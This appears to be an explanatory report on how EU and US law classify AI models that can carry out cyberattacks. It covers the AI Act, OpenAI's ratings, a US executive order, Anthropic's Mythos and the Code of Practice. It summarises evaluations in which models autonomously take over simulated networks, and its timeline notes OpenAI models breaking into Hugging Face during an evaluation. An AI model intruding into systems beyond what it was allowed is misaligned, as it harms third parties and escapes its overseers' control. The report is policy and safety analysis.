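# How EU and US law treat AI models that can carry out cyberattacks

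## What a cyber-capable model is, and what "high-risk" means in each legal system

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can materially help someone find flaws in software, exploit them, or break into a computer network. Developers rarely build such models only for hacking. The ability comes with general skill at reading and writing code, so a model that office workers use to automate spreadsheets may also be able to take over a company's network.

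The European Union and the United States both have rules that affect these models, but neither has a statute written specifically for them. The EU relies mainly on the AI Act, a general regulation on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024. The US rules come from a presidential order, export controls and state laws, especially California's.

The meaning of "high-risk" depends on who is using the term. The EU AI Act classifies software that sorts job applications as "high-risk", but it does not classify a model that way just because the model can break into a corporate network unaided. Colorado used "high-risk" in roughly the EU's sense until May 2026, and OpenAI uses "High" to mean something else.

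### What current models can do

An attack on an organisation usually has several steps. The attacker studies the target and finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a badly chosen setting. The attacker then uses an exploit, which is a piece of code or a technique that turns the flaw into access. Once inside, the attacker collects passwords and wider permissions, moves from machine to machine, and finally carries out the aim of the attack, such as copying data or seizing control of the network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, divides this process into seven stages.

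Testers measure single steps and whole attacks separately. For single steps, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's November 2025 estimate was every eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

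Finding new flaws in real products is harder, and results are more uneven. The company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its September 2026 paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty tier.

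To test whether models can carry out whole attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a 32-step attack on a small company network. The model started with access to the network, which had a planted route in and no defenders.

The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder, with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the model's median cost at about $168 per success and its fastest run at 5 hours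 18 minutes.

That result has limits. AISI switched the models' cyber safeguards off, so the figures do not show what the public can get from the released product. No security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the best models can plan and finish an intrusion into a fairly well-built network, but weak evidence about the initial break-in and no evidence about getting past alert defenders. Thesis9 notes that AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

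### The dual-use problem

Almost every task in these tests is also useful to defenders. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often have to prove that someone could exploit it before anybody will pay for the repair. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tools, calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and lists penetration testing (hired, authorised break-ins) and malware analysis among the defensive jobs that use attackers' techniques. In 2026 AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to test the security of a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found several real misconfigurations, which the institute fixed.

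The same thing is happening across the software industry. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne credited AI with getting flaws found and fixed faster than ever, but warned in the same speech that attackers could now exploit long-neglected flaws on a scale "once unimaginable".

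Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is disputed, but there are reasons to expect attackers to benefit first. A patch protects only the people who install it. A defender whose AI agent crashes a server has caused an outage, while an attacker loses nothing if the same thing happens. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

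Evidence from real attacks came later than evidence from tests. At the start of November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the many newly found flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed.

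A flat ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks would take them away from the people who patch software, while attackers who had already downloaded one would keep it. Most measures in force therefore apply to access and safeguards rather than the ability itself. They cover who may use the model, which requests it refuses, and who monitors it. In a typical case from early 2026, OpenAI routed suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a weaker model, but let users who verified their identity keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for security work.

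### Five labels that sound alike

| Label | Who applies it | What it turns on | Does hacking ability count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system (EU AI Act) | The system's provider, under the Act's lists | Use | No |
| Systemic-risk model (EU AI Act) | The law itself, or the European Commission by decision | Capability, which the Act presumes above a level of computing power | Yes, among other things |
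| High rating | OpenAI | Company judgement, based on tests | Yes, for the cybersecurity rating |
| Covered frontier model (US) | The Director of the National Security Agency | Measured capability on a classified benchmark | Yes, it is the whole test |
| High-risk system (Colorado, repealed) | Businesses, under state law | Use in decisions about people | No |

One product can fall under several of these categories at once. Suppose a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on top of a leading cyber-capable model. In the EU, the tool is a high-risk AI system because it helps decide who gets credit. The underlying model may be a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, and its developer may have rated it High or above. The bank's duties are separate from the developer's, and the tool would still be high-risk if the bank switched to a model with no hacking ability.

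#### The EU's two categories

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and the Act's four risk levels apply to systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the high-risk uses, including CV-sorting software, credit scoring, and safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. Hacking is neither on that list nor among the nine practices the Act bans. The ban on "exploitation of vulnerabilities" concerns vulnerable people, such as children, not software flaws.

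A hacking tool could still become high-risk because of how it is used. The European Commission applies the ordinary rules for AI systems and models to AI agents, meaning systems that act on their surroundings. If an operator used such an agent as a safety component of a power grid, the agent would be high-risk.

The AI Act covers cyber-capable models mainly through its other category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

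The difference affects when duties apply as well as what they are. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. The postponement did not give cyber-capable models a reprieve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out, while the amendment was still under negotiation, that the delay does not directly affect the EU's powers over developers of general-purpose models.

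#### A developer's own rating

OpenAI's High rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, a company document first published in December 2023. OpenAI, not a regulator, assigns the rating after running tests and consulting experts. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

High is no longer the top of the scale in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its forthcoming Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days, which shows how much the classification depends on the company's judgement. By 1 September, it had settled on Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws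 of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

Words like "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. Someone could have argued for a lower rating because Astra solved nothing in Irregular's top tier. AISI's later results support OpenAI's choice, particularly on the second test. But the rating is still OpenAI's own, and it matters legally mainly because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines.

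#### The US federal label

"Covered frontier model" is the only government label of the five that was built around hacking. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Federal agencies measure a model's cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model crosses the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* stresses that developers take part voluntarily and that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

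The EU and US labels therefore fall short in different ways. The EU imposes binding duties on a broad category, in which cyber capability is one concern among several. The US has a category that closely fits cyber-capable models, but relies on voluntary cooperation for them.

#### Colorado, and state laws on jobs and loans

In US state law, "high-risk" has mostly meant automated decisions about people. Colorado passed the best-known example in May 2024 but repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* recounts the events before the repeal: two delays, a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI and an intervention by the US Department of Justice.

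The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the "high-risk" category. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the new law as covering automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. People affected get disclosures and, in some cases, human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. Neither the original law nor its replacement addresses a model's ability to break into a network.

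### Who does what

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and EU institutions on network security and helps them handle large incidents, but does not supervise AI developers.

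In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, tests models for the government. It also assesses foreign models. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and AISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, administers the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export licensing and can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence.

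### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts its law on high-risk AI systems.
- **June 2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- **2 February 2025:** The AI Act's first bans begin to apply.
- **July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models may follow to show compliance.
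- **2 August 2025:** Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, without enforcement powers for the Commission.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI gives a model its High cybersecurity rating for the first time.
- **April 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview completes an AISI cyber range, a first for any model.
- **14 May 2026:** Colorado repeals and replaces its 2024 law.
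- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus enters into force and delays the EU's high-risk duties.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.
- **1 September 2026:** OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity.
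- **24 November 2026:** The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.
- **1 December 2026:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

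## Claude Mythos and the EU AI Act's categories

In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and decided not to put it on general sale. Instead, it gave the model to Project Glasswing, a consortium of mostly US technology and security companies, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had comparable tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page model card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* quotes the company as saying that it did not plan to make the Preview "generally available" but hoped eventually to offer "Mythos-class models at scale".

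Anthropic's reason was the model's hacking ability. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, Anthropic reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps per attempt on AISI's 32-step simulated attack, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

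That ability raises three issues under the AI Act. Products built on the model might be high-risk AI systems. The model itself might be a systemic-risk model. But the duties for systemic-risk models might not apply at all if Anthropic never "placed" Mythos on the EU market.

### Why hacking ability does not make a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets two tests for whether an AI system is high-risk. A system meets the first if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product before sale. It meets the second if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Neither test depends on what the system could do if misused.

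Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, determine that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when it is foreseeable. So Mythos would not become a high-risk system if a criminal used it to break into a hospital. It would not become one if a security firm used it for authorised break-ins either, because Annex III does not list that work.

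Under the same draft, however, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Anthropic would therefore have to be careful how it described any agent or chat product built on Mythos that it sold in the EU. This rule probably would not apply to a tool offered only for finding and fixing software flaws. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

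#### The critical infrastructure entry

The closest entry in Annex III to hacking is point 2, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret it narrowly, as covering only components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to prevent physical harm to people or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. The draft's examples of excluded tools include decoy systems that lure attackers and software that detects unauthorised access.

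An AI system also falls within the category only if a national government has formally identified its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out.

The draft's electricity examples include two similar systems that are classified differently. A system that looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data, and so helps staff decide about load or shutdowns, is high-risk, but one that watches the grid's communication networks for intruders is not. A developer could build both on Mythos with much of the same code. The classification depends on whether the alert is about the physical state of the grid or about an intruder.

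The draft is not entirely consistent here. It says components designed only to prevent damage by third parties are not safety components, yet it counts cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a power installation's perimeter as high-risk. An intruder can damage a generator through the network as well as in person. The sentence in recital 55 is the only clear reason for treating physical security and cybersecurity differently.

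A defensive agent that can take action is a harder case. Suppose a grid operator lets a Mythos-based agent disconnect any control equipment it flags as taken over by an attacker. A false alarm could cut off a town's electricity. In July, after the Commission had published its draft, the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) revised the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But the definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, and a new Article 6(1b) reinforces this.

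An operator's case for citing recital 55 on the grounds that the agent exists solely for cybersecurity seems weak, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The draft also says that its excluded grid monitor alerts staff and "operates independently" of the systems controlling physical operations. An agent that can switch those systems off does not fit that description. It would probably be high-risk, at least at a designated critical entity, while one that only raised alerts would not.

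Recital 55 is also less helpful on the product route. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, AI used for cybersecurity may be in scope on this route. This depends on how far the AI controls or influences a hazardous process, and whether its failure could create or increase a risk. Security software inside a medical device could therefore be high-risk even when similar software on an office network is not.

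#### Who would carry the duties, and when

Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If a supplier turned a Mythos-based assistant into a safety controller for a power grid, the supplier would take on those duties instead of Anthropic. Anthropic would still have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

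The summary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* gives the main duties for providers of high-risk systems:

- run a risk-management system
- check and govern the data used
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- give the businesses that use the system adequate information about it
- provide for human oversight
- make the system accurate, robust and secure

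The last of these concerns the system's own resistance to attack. It does not limit what the system can do to other people's computers.

The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid operator that installed a defensive agent in mid-2027 and left its design unchanged might never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Few operators would leave a security product unchanged for long, so the exemption is probably narrower in practice.

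### How a model like Mythos becomes a systemic-risk model

The systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions. Mythos clearly qualifies as general-purpose, since it outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 across a broad range of tasks, not just in security.

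The Commission explains "high impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The simplest check is the amount of computation used in training, because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and another four when training corrects it. As an illustration, with invented figures that are not those of Mythos, take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

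6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This model crosses the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. The estimate leaves out later stages, such as training by trial and error on coding tasks. A developer has to include the compute from those stages because the Act counts cumulative compute.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer in this example would know from its training plan that it was going to cross the threshold, so the duty could arise before training had finished. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it may designate the model.

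A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only when the developer is told that the Commission has accepted it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. It is hard to imagine Anthropic arguing this for Mythos, given what it had published about the model. CMS saw "little doubt" that Mythos would qualify as a systemic-risk model.

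Recital 110 lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the systemic risks that deserve attention, including help with finding flaws, exploiting them and using them in operations. The passage doesn't put hacking models into the systemic-risk category, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A model qualifies through its general capabilities, so a leading model that was bad at hacking would still qualify. Hacking is one of the risks that the developer of a qualifying model must then deal with.

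Under the recital, the level of risk also depends on a model's reach, autonomy, access to tools and method of release. Anthropic could reasonably count the small number of Mythos users as a safeguard when assessing the remaining risk, but that number does not affect whether the model meets the compute threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

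### A small model trained only for hacking

The threshold is a poor fit for a small model that is very good at one dangerous thing. Another hypothetical model has 8 billion parameters and is trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. A security firm then trains it further on 500 billion tokens of specialised material, which adds about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 3% of the original total.

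The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The firm in this example uses far less, so it could make the model much better at breaking into networks without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

If the model can still do a wide range of tasks, it remains a general-purpose model, and whoever counts as its provider owes the basic duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns cyberattacks. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, so shrinking a model does not avoid these duties.

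If the model can do almost nothing except hack, it may not be a general-purpose model. The Commission would then have no power to designate it, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. Hacking is not a listed high-risk use either, so the model can fall outside both categories.

The Commission can designate small models that are still fairly general as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepted that some models below the threshold could pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, capability tests,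 user numbers and access to tools.

These criteria are used to decide whether a model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which may be hard to show for a small hacking model. Its developer would argue that it matches those models in only one field, and could add that Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment and that many of the criteria measure size or breadth. The Commission could reply that impact is a separate ground, and that a model able to disable hospitals across Europe has a comparable impact even if it is poor at other tasks. The wording allows that argument, though the Commission would probably need strong test results for the particular model. A developer that lost could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new reasons.

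The Commission must also adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. That would help only a little here, because a threshold low enough to cover an 8-billion-parameter hacking model would also cover many harmless ones.

### Was Mythos ever "placed on the market"?

The duties don't apply to a model that nobody has placed on the EU market, even if it meets every technical condition. The European Commission interprets placing a model on the market as first making it available in the Union, whether through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model remotely), a download, a cloud service or another product. The Commission also counts internal use if the model is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.

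The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

| Situation | Placed on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| A US partner uses the model only in the United States | Probably not |
| One company in the EU receives access through an API | Probably yes |
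| The developer uses the model only for research on later models | Probably not |
| The developer runs a service for EU customers that depends on the model | Probably yes |
| An attacker outside the EU uses a model blocked in the EU against a European target | Unclear, probably not |

The second row matters most for Project Glasswing. The Commission's explanation doesn't require a public launch or a minimum number of customers, so supplying a model only to selected customers still counts. If even one partner had been able to use Mythos from an office in Dublin or Munich, Anthropic would have struggled to deny that the model was available in the Union.

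Anthropic's best reply would have been the research exclusion, which CMS thinks it could probably have relied on. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS doubts that Project Glasswing counted as such testing. That reading seems generous, because the partners went beyond laboratory measurement and used Mythos to find flaws in products that people depended on, which is what a paying customer would have bought it for.

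The attacker in the last row raises a different problem. The Act also covers some providers and users outside the EU when the output of their AI system is "used in the Union", but CMS finds it unclear whether an attack on European computers would count. Even if it did, that rule covers systems, while the systemic-risk duties fall on providers of models, so the rule might not make those duties apply to Anthropic.

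Purely internal use leaves the largest gap. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research for a year, and the model could be stolen or escape its controls during that time. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the Act already helps here, because it applies from the pre-training phase to models planned for the EU market. The Commission takes a similar view on notification. But this early coverage depends on the company planning to put the model on the EU market. Anthropic hopes to sell "Mythos-class" models, which supports early duties for the successors it means to release. That hope is a much weaker basis for early duties on the Preview, which the company had no plan to release generally.

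### What the Commission asked for and what it got

Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission could talk to it before settling these points. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April that the AI Office was talking to the company under the Code. The Commission would not say whether they were discussing Mythos or the office had access to it. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was also talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how the model worked, but could not test it. AISI, in London, had published its own test results within six days of the announcement.

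Some coverage made the EU response sound more forceful than it was. Tech Jacks Solutions headlined its article *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, but the text, which relied on Courthouse News, described discussions about the model's systemic risks, a much weaker step than a formal inquiry.

They did not lead to access either, at least at first. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber with the AI Office, European governments and businesses. Besides needing Anthropic's consent, Europeans later faced a US export-control order on Claude Mythos 5.

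In April, the Commission could ask Anthropic for Mythos but could not compel the company to hand it over, largely because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year before those powers began as one of notifications and "technical compliance dialogues".

CMS thought the Commission could designate Mythos even without having tested it, but expected the Commission to be cautious. Caution made sense because a formal decision would have confirmed that Mythos was a systemic-risk model, which hardly anyone disputed, without settling whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market.

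### Should the release of such a model need approval?

Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, goes further and wants a future revision of the AI Act to require authorisation before systemic-risk models go on the market. EU law does not usually let companies decide alone whether to sell medicines, aircraft or chemicals. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider may sell a high-risk hiring tool, but it has no such step for systemic-risk models. Farrell also points out that restraint by one company does not bind the others. Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a similarly capable model with far fewer restrictions on access.

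Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation. Providers assess their own systems for all other uses, including hiring, which weakens the comparison with hiring tools. Requiring official approval of AI models would therefore be much stricter than the rules for most high-risk systems and closer to the treatment of medicines.

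Developers that follow the Code of Practice already have to do something comparable. According to CMS, they must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before placing a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. One objection is that the developer judges its own model. However, its duties continue after release, when users may find ways around the safeguards or connect the model to new tools. A one-time approval would not reflect those changes unless someone kept checking. The Commission can now also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

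CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the legal text mostly covers the problem already and that the EU should build the capacity to enforce it. Its main worry is open-weight models, which people can copy without the developer's involvement. These models give some support to Farrell. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off after discovering a serious problem, so continuing supervision may be enough. Once a developer has published the weights, a recall achieves very little, so a regulator can only usefully intervene before release. An approval rule would still not stop a developer outside the EU that ignored it, which is CEPS's point about enforcement against the Chinese company DeepSeek.

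Requiring approval would not have changed much for Mythos either. Anthropic was not asking to sell the model in Europe, so there would have been no application to refuse. The problem for European officials was that they had no chance to examine the model.

Both proposals depend on that kind of expertise. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities itself, without relying on developers' statements. ENISA has since begun its own tests. Farrell reported in April that the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser, more than a year after applications opened, and that its technology specialists worked on one-year contracts and could stay for at most six years. AISI, by contrast, could pay technical experts twice the normal civil service salary. Without people who can run the tests, an approval authority would have to rely on the developer's own results, much as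 the Code does now.

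## What the EU requires of developers whose models pose a cyber-offence risk

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that developing, selling or using the model could create in the EU
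- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft

Neither of the first two duties, quoted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, mentions hacking. The definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is also broad. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

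The third duty is already disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

Lawmakers kept the Act vague so that it would not go out of date. Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but they take years to write. The EU therefore had 13 independent experts write the Code of Practice in eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants commenting on drafts, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out specific steps for meeting the four duties.

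### Who signed, and what everyone else must show

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists most of the best-known Western developers as signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 full signatories are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies when the Commission announced the first signatories, and the Commission keeps updating its list.

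Many of these companies probably have no model that the chapter covers. Soder and Prović report that the chapter's drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 developers at a time.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it restricted innovation, and TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies. Not signing does not exempt these developers from Article 55. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

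A developer that has not signed the Code would have to write its own account of how it tests its model, limits misuse and protects the weights (the trained parameters), and persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate. It could leave out the Code's risk tiers if it had a better method. Soder and Prović expect such alternatives to attract more scrutiny and think most developers will find the Code the practical choice.

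The Commission can still find that a developer that signed the Code broke the law. Signing gives the developer a recognised way to argue that it complies and a lighter administrative burden, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that following the Code creates a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but Article 55 uses that phrase for harmonised standards.

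### One model, from risk to release

To illustrate the chapter's steps, suppose a signatory called Alder wants to sell a new coding model in the EU. Alder and all its figures are invented. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, also uses a hypothetical developer to draft a complete framework in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

#### The risk and the attack scenarios

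Every signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must assess cyber offence, even if it thinks its own model is harmless. The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can add to this risk by letting less skilled people carry out such attacks, or by letting skilled attackers do much more damage.

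The definition is mainly about people misusing a model. A model that broke into a network without anyone asking it to would also pose a risk of loss of control, which signatories must assess separately.

Alder then has to write scenarios showing how the harm could happen. It chooses three:

- A small gang with little training uses the model to extort money from a group of hospitals.
- An experienced gang uses it to attack hundreds of companies at once, where it could previously manage only a few.
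- A thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards.

Alder chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate". This choice affects the tests, because testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenarios could. Leaving out the experienced gang would weaken that requirement, although testers would still have to use state-of-the-art methods.

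#### Tiers and tests

Alder sets out its risk tiers in its safety framework. For cyber offence, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Alder must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

| Alder's tier (invented) | Test result that triggers it | Safeguards |
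|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes single tasks that take an expert up to a day | Refusals and ordinary account monitoring |
| 2 | Takes over an undefended simulated network in at least 50% of runs | Vetted users only, with dedicated misuse monitoring |
| 3 | Takes over a simulated network with active defenders in at least 20% of runs | No release |

Under the Code, Alder's managers must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The full risk assessment only has to be finished before release, although CMS described a two-week deadline for it.

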